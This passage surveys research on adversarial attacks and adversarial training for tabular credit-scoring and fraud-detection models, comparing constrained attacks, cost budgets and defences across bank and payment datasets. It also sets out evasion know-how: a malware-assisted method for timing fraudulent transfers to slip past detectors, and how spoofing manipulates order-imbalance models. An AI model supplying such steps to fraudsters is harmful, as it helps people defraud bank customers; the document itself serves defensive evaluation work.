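A *feasible success* is a record that obeys all the rules and for which the attack changed the model's decision. The table gives averages over three runs for a small neural network without a defence. The datasets are Lending Club loans and IEEE-CIS, a public set of about 590,000 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent.

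| Treatment of the rules | Lending Club, PR-AUC | Lending Club, feasible successes | IEEE-CIS, PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS, feasible successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – |
| Ignored | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0.0 |
| Invalid records filtered out afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0.0 |
| Enforced during the attack | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| Enforced, with a mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 |

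The unconstrained attack changes the loan amount, interest rate and payment separately, so the altered Lending Club records almost never satisfy the formula. A tester who filtered out the records that break the formula would find about four successful attacks in a test set of about 26,800 loans and might call the model safe, but an attacker who knows the formula can keep the three values consistent with it. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient attacks in their Lending Club study do not fully follow such rules.

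The filtered PR-AUC is even less informative. On IEEE-CIS, no altered record passed the filter, yet the filtered score equals the clean one. The test must therefore have scored the original records in place of the rejected ones, so the result measures the model's performance on unaltered records.

Random guessing would give a PR-AUC of 0.20 on the Lending Club loans, and a model that ranked every bad loan below every good one would score about 0.11. The attack therefore almost completely reversed the ranking, even when it was constrained by the rules and could not change the masked fields.

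The mask raised the number of feasible successes on Lending Club, even though it restricts the attacker. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without the mask. Without it, a quarter of the altered records broke some rule other than the instalment formula, such as the rule that a borrower's open accounts can't exceed their total accounts. The mask probably prevented this by keeping such fields at their original, valid values.

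On IEEE-CIS, the mask cut feasible successes from 93.7 to 4.3 and restored PR-AUC almost to its clean level. According to Zeng and colleagues, the mask helped more here than on Lending Club because most of the predictive information in IEEE-CIS is in fields that a fraudster can't edit. The Lending Club model relies on fields that borrowers fill in, so an attacker limited to those fields can still do full damage. A third dataset, of simulated card payments, fell in between, with 17.0 feasible successes without the mask and 13.0 with it.

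### Why the counts are uncertain

The count of successful attacks on the Lending Club dataset may be too high. The published rules for that dataset list a category check only for the loan's term, and the repair step only recomputes the payment. If borrowers can also change the loan's purpose, as Zeng and colleagues say, a record whose purpose is 90% "car" and 10% "small business" may have passed as feasible. The count also includes every changed decision, so some of the successes may be cases in which the model now refuses a good borrower.

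The IEEE-CIS count is probably too low because the budget rules out any change of category, whereas a real fraudster can switch to another device or email address. An attack that can move each number by at most 0.1 can only lower the true card type from 1 to 0.9 and raise another from 0 to 0.1, and the repair then restores the true type.

The choice of attack can matter as much as whether attacks must respect the data's rules. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a boosted-tree model that detects intrusions in computer networks. They scored robustness from 0 to 100, giving little weight to attacks that produce impossible records. Its worst-case score was 73 against ordinary attacks and 13 against attacks that respect the rules. However, only the second group included A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data. Without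 A2PM, the published figures give that group a worst-case score of about 56. Enforcing the rules therefore accounts for about 17 points of the 60-point drop, and adding A2PM accounts for the other 43 or so.

### Defences under the stricter rules

Zeng and colleagues then compared three defences: adversarial training on CAPGD examples, clipping any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average, and averaging the predictions of a neural network, a logistic regression and XGBoost. The table gives PR-AUC under the attack with enforced rules and a mask, except for the European card payments, whose anonymised fields have no rules to enforce.

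| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Hardened | Clipping | Three models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated cards | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European cards | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training made a large difference on Lending Club, where the results hardly varied between runs. On IEEE-CIS the gain of 0.041 was not much larger than the variation between runs, and on the European cards there was no gain.

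The hardened Lending Club model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did on clean data. It may be a better model, or it may have learned to recognise altered records, as the hardened models of Niewzwaag and colleagues did. Its score on clean data would help to distinguish these explanations, but the comparison of defences omits it.

Clipping values at three standard deviations fails because an attack that moves them by 0.1 standard deviations rarely pushes them past that limit. Clipping worsened the results on the two payment datasets with enforced rules, probably because extreme values are often a sign of fraud.

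Three runs are too few for the European card data, where each test set contains about ten frauds. Zeng and colleagues also trained and tested with the same kind of attack at the same budget, so the results do not show how well the hardened model would resist a different attack.

The evidence on tree models is even weaker. CAPGD needs gradients, so Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost mainly with Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. They ran it only with the rules ignored or applied afterwards, so FraudBench does not measure how well XGBoost would withstand an attacker who follows the rules throughout.

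Filtering changed the reported robustness ranking of the models. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost last when the rules were ignored, and filtering reversed the order. But because the filtered scores are close to the clean scores, the ranking after filtering mostly reflects how well the models perform without an attack.

On the European card data, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, a second black-box attack that needs only the model's final decisions. The two attacks may have differed in how much they altered the records. Even so, a firm that ran only Square Attack would have missed XGBoost's weakness to HopSkipJump.

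### How attacks learned to follow the rules

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys the rule and grows as the record moves away from it. For the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts, the penalty is

max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

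and for the instalment formula it is the difference between the stated payment and the correct one. Their gradient attack, C-PGD, then looks for the permitted change that maximises

model's loss − sum of the penalties

Some rules have no useful gradient, so C-PGD repairs the affected fields after each step.

Their other attack, MoEvA2, is a genetic search that uses only the model's scores:

1. Start with many identical copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules.
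2. Combine fields from pairs of records and randomly change some of the mutable ones.
3. Judge each new record on three things: how close it comes to the decision the attacker wants, how far it is from the original and how badly it breaks the rules.
4. Keep the best records and repeat.

Simonetto and colleagues tried the attacks on 4,000 Lending Club loans from the class a lender would want to refuse. Ordinary PGD had no feasible successes against a neural network. Repairing its records with a mathematical solver didn't help, because the repaired records no longer fooled the model. C-PGD succeeded on 9.85% of the loans and MoEvA2 on 97.48%. Against a random forest, MoEvA2 succeeded on 41.51%.

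*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced CAPGD, the attack used in FraudBench, as an improvement on C-PGD. CAPGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It carries some momentum from one step to the next, which helps it get past small obstacles. After every step, it recomputes each field that a formula determines. It runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid records.

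CAA, the attack in TabularBench, applies CAPGD first and then runs MoEvA2 on the records where CAPGD failed to change the model's decision. The table shows recall on bad Lending Club loans under each attack. C-PGD changed no decisions here, so its column also shows the recall without an attack.

| Network | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
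| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

With C-PGD alone, a tester would have concluded that all five networks were perfectly robust. CAPGD and MoEvA2 find different weaknesses, with CAPGD much better against VIME and MoEvA2 much better against TabTransformer. Combining them in CAA also saves time, because MoEvA2, the slower search, has fewer records left to process. Against VIME, CAA took 13 seconds and MoEvA2 alone took 49.

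Giving the attack more computation can also overturn a good result. On a dataset of network traffic from hijacked computers, RLN still caught 94% of the malicious traffic after CAA's standard search. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled the length of the search, RLN caught less than 40%, and at ten times the standard length it caught none.

### Budgets in money

A budget in standard deviations, like the one in FraudBench, treats a change of email address and a forged payslip as the same kind of thing. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, put a price on each change instead and add up the prices. They consider two kinds of attacker. One has a fixed sum to spend on each attempt. The other will spend whatever still leaves an acceptable profit:

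cost of the changes ≤ gain from success − minimum profit

A fraudster who wants to make at least $50 on each payment can spend up to $150 to get a $200 payment through and up to $1,950 to get a $2,000 payment through. A stress test that fixed the fraudster's budget at $150 would badly underestimate the risk to the larger payment.

The attack works on any model that returns a score. At each step, it makes the change that shifts the score most per dollar. Against TabNet, it cost on average 3% more than the cheapest possible attack.

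Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change only the card type, email domain and device type of the IEEE-CIS payments. Averaged over a logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet, the attack succeeded on 45% of correctly classified payments with a budget of $10 per attempt, and on 57% with $30. Each success against TabNet earned about $125 on average. The FraudBench budget rules out these changes of category, so the 4.3 feasible successes there are not evidence that IEEE-CIS models are safe. The prices are estimates, and a fraudster's real costs could differ.

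This attack is too slow for adversarial training, so Kireev and colleagues replace the true costs with a simpler approximation that PGD can handle. The approximation never overstates the cost of a change, so training covers every change the attacker can afford and some the attacker can't. Against the trained models, attackers made a profit only by spending more than the assumed budget.

Training a model against attackers with a fixed budget can make it more vulnerable to attackers who seek profit. On applications to the lender Home Credit, one model trained this way let profit-seeking attackers earn more than the ordinary model did. Fixed-budget training protects small and large loans equally, although large loans are worth far more to an attacker. Training that bases the budget for each loan on its value worked better against profit-seeking attackers and about as well against those with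 a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues recommend this value-based training to firms that don't know which kind of attacker they face.

They also compare every defence with a model that ignores all the mutable features, so attacks of this kind cannot affect it. On IEEE-CIS, removing the three mutable fields lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. A hardened model that is less accurate than this is worse than leaving the fields out, as happened with training against a budget of $30. On the Home Credit data, where attackers could change 28 of the 33 fields, the model without those fields was only 55.6% accurate, little better than guessing.

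### Training on impossible records

Feasible attacks are slow to run and take expert work to set up, so a developer may prefer to train on impossible records, which are easier to generate, and hope that the protection carries over to feasible attacks. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in three fields outside finance.

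| Task | Ordinary model | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hijacked computers from network traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Detecting malicious Windows programs | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The figures are robust accuracy against a realistic attack. On network traffic, none of the PGD records used in training obeyed the rules, yet training on them protected the model completely. The realistic attack mainly changed one field, the number of bytes sent through a particular port, and PGD also changed that field most. The two attacks moved the records in nearly the same direction.

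For malicious programs, the realistic and unrealistic attacks made changes in very different directions, and the realistic attack's changes were far larger. Increasing the number of unrealistic training records from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if such records don't help in small numbers, more of them won't help either.

MoEvA2 was among the attacks that failed to protect the malware detector when used for training, although all its records satisfied the written rules. Those records were lists of numbers that might not correspond to any working program, whereas the realistic attack altered actual programs and checked that they ran. Similarly, a loan record can satisfy the instalment formula but describe a job and income that no applicant could document.

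The closest evidence from finance is encouraging for some models. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues state that they trained their hardened Lending Club networks on PGD examples, so TabTransformer and RLN made their large gains against CAA without training on it. VIME gained far less. A lender could take a few hundred feasible attacks on its own model and check whether attacks that need little compute change the same fields in the same direction before relying on them for training.

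### Attacks in periods of economic stress

Test design also matters for comparisons between periods. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) reports that attacks do nearly twice as much damage during economic stress. Baviskar divided Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US stock market, and trained one boosted-tree model on loans from calm periods, when the VIX was below 15, and another on loans from periods when it was above 20. Baviskar then used PGD to attack 2,000 test loans for each model.

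The attack lowered ROC AUC from 1.0000 to 0.9554 in the calm periods and from 1.0000 to 0.9123 in the stressed ones. Dividing the second loss by the first gives the headline factor:

0.0877 / 0.0446 = 1.97

No lender can rank applicants perfectly, and models of Lending Club defaults score only about 0.72 without leaked outcomes. Baviskar presents the perfect scores as a control showing that both periods were equally easy to predict, but it is much more likely that the data included something recorded after the borrower defaulted. If so, the attack measured how easily one can alter that field, which a real applicant couldn't do.

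Using two models is another problem, because their thresholds may differ for reasons unrelated to the economy. The calm model learned from about 166,000 loans and the other from about 101,000. A fairer test would train a single model and attack it on loans from both periods.

The study's other measures do not support its headline result. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points in calm periods and 38 in stressed ones, and the predicted loss per loan rose by 213% and 198%. When each model flagged the riskier half of its loans, the attack raised the share of defaulters missed by 1.4 percentage points in calm periods and 4.1 in stressed ones. That difference, which Baviskar describes as nearly threefold, is only about 5 loans against 15. When the models flagged only the riskiest tenth, the increase was slightly larger in calm periods.

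The attack was poorly suited to the models. It estimated gradients by changing each field by 0.0001, but a tree model's score changes in jumps, so most of these estimates would be zero. The US had no recession in 2014 or 2015, so the "stress" was a few spells of stock market volatility. It is still not known whether loan models are easier to fool in a recession.

### Testing, retraining and testing again

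A firm can combine the two defences in a cycle:

1. List the mutable features, the rules that connect them and the cost of each change. Attack the current model with both a gradient method and a search, enforcing the rules at every step.
2. Keep the altered records that obey the rules and win the decision an attacker would want. Add them to the training data with their correct labels and retrain the model.
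3. Design new attacks against the retrained model, on records not used in training. Include at least one method that played no part in the retraining, and a larger budget than the one used there.
4. Check how many bad cases the new model catches and how many good customers it refuses when nobody attacks. Compare it with a model that ignores the mutable features. If the new attacks still succeed, return to step 2.

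In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues carried out much of this cycle on Lending Club loans, giving the test attacks four times the budget of the training attacks. Retraining a random forest on MoEvA2's successful, feasible attacks cut MoEvA2's success rate from 41.51% to 3.90%. The neural network improved much less, although MoEvA2 needed about 100 rounds of search, up from 12, to reach a success rate of 84%.

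They also tried to make the rules harder to satisfy by adding fields to each record. Each new field equals 1 if exactly one of two other fields is above average, and 0 otherwise. An attack has to keep the new fields consistent with the old ones. Together with retraining, this reduced MoEvA2's success rate against the random forest to 0.77%. But a lender would calculate these fields itself, so a real applicant would satisfy the new rules automatically. Part of the gain may therefore come from obstructing the attack's search rather than from a safer model. An attack that recomputes the extra fields after every step, as CAPGD does with the instalment, would be a better test.

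The results for the neural network show why the retest needs an attack that the developer held out of training:

| Retrained on | Success rate of C-PGD | Success rate of MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| C-PGD examples | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| MoEvA2 examples | 2.70% | 85.20% |

Training on MoEvA2, the stronger attack, gave better protection against both MoEvA2 and C-PGD. Training on C-PGD achieved little. A developer who also tested with C-PGD would have found that the model withstood more than 91% of attacks, but MoEvA2 still got almost 95% of the bad loans approved.

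## Experiments on data from banks, payment firms and markets

Public loan and card data lack much of what a bank's model uses, such as the customer's payment history and the rules the bank's systems impose. A few research groups have instead tested attacks and defences on firms' own records. Their main studies date from 2020 to 2023, before tabular foundation models, so the figures describe an earlier generation of models.

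### A bank's overdraft model

The MoEvA2 search attack used on Lending Club loans grew out of CoEvA2, which Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues published in 2020 in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*. CoEvA2 targeted the overdraft model of BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. When a payment would overdraw an account, the model, a random forest of 500 trees, either approves the overdraft or refuses it and refers the case to an employee, who can overrule the refusal. Employees do not review approvals, so an attacker only has to fool the model.

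The bank supplied 400,000 overdraft requests, each with 46 fields. The model classified 80% of the test requests correctly. The attacker could change 16 of the fields, knew the rules that connect the fields, and could see the model's scores but not its parameters.

Three standard attacks changed the model's decision on 17% to 80% of the requests, but none of the altered records satisfied the bank's rules. CoEvA2 evolves a population of 40 candidate records over 10,000 rounds and ranks them by a weighted sum of four aims. The weights are 1,000 for satisfying the rules, 100 for a large overdraft, 2 for fooling the model and 1 for staying close to the original record. The search started from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly refused, and for 8.45% of them it found a feasible manipulation that secured an overdraft of more than 1,000 currency units.

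If overdrafts of any size count, a feasible record fooled the model for 17.2% of the requests. When the attack did not aim for a large overdraft, this share rose to 18.79%, but none of those overdrafts exceeded 1,000 units. A tester who ignored the amounts would have rated this version slightly higher.

The search needs far more access than a customer has, because it scores hundreds of thousands of candidates for each request. The 4,000 searches took about 24 days on the bank's server. Successful searches, however, had usually satisfied the rules and reached the largest permitted overdraft within 200 rounds, or about 8,000 candidates. The 8.45% is therefore best read as a measure of the model's weak points, which an insider or someone with a good substitute model could exploit.

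Ghamizi and colleagues then retrained the model on 4,000 of the successful manipulations, labelled as requests to refuse. They ran CoEvA2 again on 4,000 different requests, and it failed on all of them. This result gives 95% confidence that the same attack would succeed on fewer than 0.1% of similar requests, but the bound does not cover other attacks. When Simonetto and colleagues later retrained a random forest on Lending Club loans, MoEvA2 still succeeded on 3.90% of them.

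The study also does not report how the retrained model performs on unmanipulated requests, and the model might have stopped the attack partly by refusing more honest customers. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest running it alongside the original model as a detector. If the original approves a request and the retrained model refuses it, the request is probably manipulated. In every other case, the bank follows the original. False alarms would be honest requests that the original approves and the retrained model refuses, and the published results do not show how many there are.

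### Evading a detector that looks at past payments

Unlike a model that assesses a single overdraft request, a fraud detector compares each payment with the customer's earlier ones. In another 2020 study, *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues attacked such detectors using data from a large banking group. The data included about 549,000 online transfers from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. The bank had removed all frauds from the data, so the researchers worked with its experts to create artificial ones, which made up about 1% of the total.

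The detectors use aggregates such as the number of transfers in the past day, the total sent in the past month and the gap between the new transfer and the customer's average. An attack that alters these aggregates directly may result in a combination that no sequence of transfers could produce.

The attack of Carminati and colleagues works forward from the transfer:

1. The thief trains a substitute model, a random forest, on an old set of bank transfers.
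2. Malware on the victim's device gives the thief a month of the victim's transfers and the ability to send new ones.
3. The thief chooses an amount and a time, calculates the aggregates that would result and scores them with the substitute.
4. If the substitute flags the transfer, the thief discards it. Otherwise the thief sends it.

Trying every second of the month would take too long. The counts and totals change only when a transfer enters or leaves a time window, so the thief tries only the moments just after these changes. For example, a transfer at 10:00 raises the one-hour total at once, and the total falls again at 11:00. With 18 past transfers and windows of an hour, a day, a week and a month, the thief has about 90 moments to try.

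The simulated thief tried to send each victim's money in 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. The bank had enough staff to inspect 1% of transfers, so each detector flagged the most suspicious 1%. The table shows the share of frauds that each detector missed when the thief knew nothing about that detector. "Ordinary frauds" are the artificial frauds in the validation data, which were not tailored to any model.

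| Detector | Ordinary frauds | €2,500 transfers | €10,000 transfers | €15,000 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63% | 60% | 62% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80% | 84% | 87% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54% | 71% | 84% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 95% | 81% | 75% |

The active-learning detector combines a search for unusual transfers with a random forest that learns from analysts' verdicts. Banksealer was the system the bank used, with settings chosen by its analysts. It missed 89% of the ordinary frauds, so its poor results are weak evidence of the attack's effect. The random forest provides much clearer evidence, because its miss rate rose from 4% to about 60% under attack.

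A thief who makes several transfers is still likely to set off an alarm. The random forest flagged at least one transfer for 93% of victims when the thief made many small transfers and for 68% when the thief made a few large ones. A bank that blocks an account after the first alarm would therefore limit its losses, even though most individual transfers get through.

Keeping the details of the detector secret gave little protection. Knowing how the bank calculated its aggregates barely helped the attacker. The neural network missed 85%, 89% and 88% of frauds in the three scenarios where the attacker lacked that knowledge, and 88%, 85% and 93% where the attacker had it. A substitute model trained on the bank's own data did slightly worse against the random forest than one trained on the older transfers.

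The thief with full knowledge of the detector could check every transfer against an exact copy of it and was never caught, but this caution reduced the number of transfers. In the scenario with €15,000 transfers, this thief stole €7.7 million from customers protected by the random forest, slightly less than the €8.1 million that the thief who knew nothing about the detector stole.

Attacks transferred less well to other models when Carminati and colleagues altered the aggregates directly. A gradient attack fooled a neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered records also fooled a random forest trained on the same data, a far lower share than on the European card data. A thief may therefore gain more from imitating the victim's habits than from following a substitute model's gradients.

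The old and new transfers came from the same bank, so the substitute model was probably more accurate than one built from another bank's data. The study did not test any defences.

### Training on imitated frauds

Three years later, several of the same researchers tested defences in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues). They used transfers from the same periods at an Italian bank, with mostly artificial frauds. Their attacker begins with evasion. Any fraud the detector misses enters its next training set labelled as genuine, so the attack turns into poisoning, and the attacker gradually steals larger amounts.

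A thief can copy the victim's usual amounts and times, but has to send the money to the thief's own account, usually over a different internet connection. To train its defence, the bank therefore takes genuine transfers at random, keeps the amount and time, and changes details such as the recipient, country, connection and session. For example, a transfer of €3,100 to an Italian account at 18:03 becomes a transfer of €3,100 to a Spanish account at the same time. The bank recalculates the aggregates and keeps the altered transfers that its current model accepts. It labels them as fraud, replaces the originals with them and retrains the model.

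Paladini and colleagues simulated attacks on 30 victims over two months. The table shows the average amount stolen across three attack strategies when the attacker knew nothing about the detector and the bank retrained it every two weeks.

| Detector | No defence | Trained on imitated frauds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,300 | 99% |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €3,800 | 93% |
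| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 | 91% |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | 75% |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | 57% |
| Active learning | €53,000 | €49,000 | 6% |

Most of the gain came from catching the attacker's first attempts. The defence worked less well once a transfer had got through and the detector had learned from it. The results are therefore more relevant to evasion than the study's focus on poisoning might suggest.

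Conventional adversarial training, with FGSM applied to the aggregates, did not help. Paladini and colleagues could try it only on the neural network, where an attacker with no knowledge of the detector stole 13% more than with no defence. An attacker with partial knowledge stole 4% less, and one with full knowledge stole 6% less. Results varied somewhat between simulations depending on the choice of victims, so these small differences probably mean that FGSM training had no effect. FGSM changes every aggregate slightly, which does not resemble the effect of a thief sending a well-timed transfer to a new account.

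The imitated frauds also helped, though less, against an attacker who knew the hardened detector completely. That attacker still avoided detection but found fewer transfers that would get through, and stole 24% to 76% less on average, depending on the detector.

The defence raised the number of false positives by 13% to 83%, and the detectors had already flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers before hardening. For a detector that starts at 5%, this means roughly 700 to 4,200 more false alarms per 100,000 genuine transfers. A bank that can inspect only 1% of its transfers would need a stricter threshold to use such a detector, which would let more fraud through.

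The artificial frauds also cover only thefts made from another device. Malware can instead redirect a transfer that the victim is making, so the connection and session are the victim's own. Training on changed connections would be less useful against that attack, and might even make the detector rely too heavily on a familiar connection as a sign that a transfer is genuine.

### Feedzai: carrying each attack into the features

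Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built the link between raw payments and aggregates into adversarial training. Their paper, *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, uses about 180 million transactions from a payment network, covering every card with a fraud and 5% of the cards without any. The model used only the roughly 34 million payments made without the physical card, mostly online, of which 1.2% were fraudulent.

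Experts had designed about 250 features for a production system, some describing the payment itself and others summarising the recent history of the card or merchant. Melo and colleagues trained boosted trees on 10 weeks of payments, adjusted them on the next 4 and tested them on the 6 after that. Splitting the data by time is more realistic than mixing the periods, because a real detector judges payments made after its training.

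#### How one change spreads

In an example from Melo and colleagues, a card has been used for payments totalling 1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of 100. If the thief lowers the current payment to 50, the total falls to 1,150. To see what happens to other features, suppose also that there were five payments and the three oldest came to 900.

| What the thief does | Payments in the past hour | Total | Average | Current payment ÷ average |
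|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 100 | 5 | 1,200 | 240 | 0.42 |
| Pays 50 | 5 | 1,150 | 230 | 0.22 |
| Pays 50 after the three oldest payments leave the window | 2 | 250 | 125 | 0.40 |
| Pays 50 with a new card that has no recent payments | 1 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The thief has changed only the amount, the time or the card, but several features change as a result. An attack applied directly to the features could lower the count from 5 to 2 and leave the total at 1,200, which no delay would produce here. Training on such records would teach the model about payments that can't happen.

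When an attack changes a payment's amount, the software can update totals exactly by adding the difference between the old and new amounts, and it can recalculate ratios from their parts. Delays are harder to handle because they change which payments fall inside each window. Recalculating every window for millions of trial attacks would be too slow, so Melo and colleagues used two approximations. For busy groups, such as all the payments to a large online shop, they looked up the feature's average value at the new hour. For small groups, such as the payments on one card, they trained models to predict the new value from the old one and the length of the delay. They dropped the features that these models predicted badly, which did not noticeably weaken the detector.

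#### What an attack costs

Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and gave each change a cost, scaled so that making every change at its maximum costs 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Internet connection | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% of the original to five times as much | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

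With an attack budget of 30, the thief can disguise the connection and location and adjust the amount or time, but cannot change cards. With a budget of 65, the thief can switch cards and make some other changes. Melo and colleagues describe the costs assigned to these changes as illustrative.

#### The training loop

1. Train an ordinary model on the original payments.
2. Take a share of the frauds in the training data and search for the changes that lower each one's fraud score the most within the budget.
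3. Carry the changes through to the features.
4. Put the altered frauds in place of the originals, still labelled as fraud, and add more trees to the model.
5. Attack the frauds in the validation data afresh, measure the updated model's performance and repeat until it stops improving.

Melo and colleagues compared random search with more systematic ways of finding changes that lower a fraud's score. The attacker in these tests sees the model's scores but not its internal workings. Random search succeeded on between about 20% and 80% of frauds, depending on the budget. Greedy search, which tries the possible changes to every field at each step and keeps the one that lowers the score most, did best at nearly every budget. For adversarial training, attacking 5% of the frauds in the training set was enough. Larger shares improved robustness faster at first, but it ended at a similar level and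 performance on unaltered data was lower.

Each round attacks the updated model, so the test avoids the outdated attacks that distorted the Lending Club results of Niewzwaag and colleagues. The search also discards any change that makes a fraud easier to spot, so the model cannot perform better under attack than on clean data.

#### What the hardened model achieved

A payment firm can act on only a limited number of alarms, so Melo and colleagues measured average recall across all thresholds that flag at most 1% of genuine payments. Random guessing would score 0.005 on this measure. Without an attack, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and caught 58% of frauds when it flagged 1% of genuine payments.

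Moderately large attacks lowered the ordinary model's score by about 30%, which would take it from 0.42 to roughly 0.29. Adversarially trained models lost less. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models kept much of their performance. On unaltered payments, adversarial training lowered the score by 4% to 7%, to about 0.40 or 0.39, and the models trained against the largest attacks lost the most.

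Whether hardening is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters tailor their payments. If it lowers performance by 4% on ordinary frauds and prevents a 30% drop on tailored ones, it is worthwhile once the tailored share exceeds 4/30, or 13% of all frauds. If it lowers performance by 7%, the share must exceed 23%. These thresholds assume that the hardened model does as well on tailored frauds as on ordinary ones, so the true thresholds are probably higher. The study does not estimate how many real frauds are tailored.

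A larger training budget did not always give a more robust model. Training with a budget of 65 worked about as well as training with 82, partly because both allow the same kinds of change. A model trained with a budget of 30 resisted small attacks best, so a firm whose fraudsters mostly adjust amounts and disguise their location would lose some protection by also preparing for card changes.

The approximations could make the hardened model look better than it is. Only altered frauds contain estimated feature values, such as an hourly average taken from the look-up table. The model could learn to treat those values as signs of fraud, although a real fraudster's payment would not contain them. But Melo and colleagues also trained and tested models without any delays, where this problem should largely disappear, and the overall pattern was similar. So this problem probably does not explain the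 main result.

In another simplification, the recent history resets to a base value each time the simulated thief switches to a new card. A real stolen card comes with its owner's history, which can make a payment look suspicious. The tests also used the same list of possible changes as the training, so they show that the model withstands new combinations of those changes, but they don't show whether it withstands changes missing from the list.

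In both Feedzai's study and that of Paladini and colleagues, adversarial training helped when the altered records reflected something a thief could do. It had no measurable effect when FGSM shifted the aggregates directly. The studies used different data and measures, so they do not show which of the two successful methods is better.

### Why market data pose a different problem

Trading models also calculate features from events that an attacker can influence. Suppose a model predicts the next price movement from the imbalance between orders:

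imbalance = (shares wanted − shares offered) / (shares wanted + shares offered)

If buyers want 600 shares and sellers offer 400, the imbalance is 0.2 and the model predicts that the price will rise. A manipulator who offers another 500 shares changes the imbalance to −0.2, and the model may sell. The manipulator can then buy at a lower price and cancel the offer. Traders call this spoofing, and many countries ban it. Spoofing is also risky because someone may accept the offer before the manipulator cancels it.

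A developer could insert such orders into past market data, recalculate the imbalance and train on the result, much as Feedzai does with payments, but the correct label would be harder to determine. A payment with a stolen card is still fraud if the thief lowers the amount, whereas a fake order can change how other traders behave and so change the price the model predicts. The recorded price reflects only what happened without the fake order. A convincing stress test would therefore need to simulate how other traders respond, and its result would depend on that simulation.

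The same difficulty arises for models that trade on news. If a false report of a takeover pushes a share price up, a model that buys at once may correctly predict the price over the next few minutes and still lose money when the company denies the report. Labelling the altered text with the original price movement would teach the model to ignore the report, which may be the right response when predicting prices a day ahead but the wrong one when predicting them a minute ahead.

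### What private data adds, and why others cannot check it

Private data contain the features that make attacks on fraud detectors difficult. Feedzai could calculate how these features would change if a payment were 50 instead of 100, which the anonymised European card data do not allow. The private data also include about 400,000 frauds (1.2% of 34 million payments), compared with 492 in the European data, so chance affects the results much less.

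Private data do not show which past frauds involved evasion, so the researchers still had to invent the attacks. In the two studies of bank transfers, they also invented most of the frauds.

| Study | Taken from the firm | Created by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ghamizi and colleagues | Overdraft requests, rules and the bank's model | Manipulated requests |
| Carminati and colleagues | Genuine transfers and one detector in use | All frauds and the other detectors |
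| Paladini and colleagues | Genuine transfers and a few real frauds | Most frauds and all detectors |
| Melo and colleagues | Payments, real frauds and production features | Altered frauds and the costs of each change |

Even real records can be unrepresentative. Feedzai's sample included every card with fraud but only one in twenty of the others. Genuine payments on defrauded cards are therefore overrepresented twentyfold relative to those on other cards, and the false-positive rate for the whole payment network could be different.

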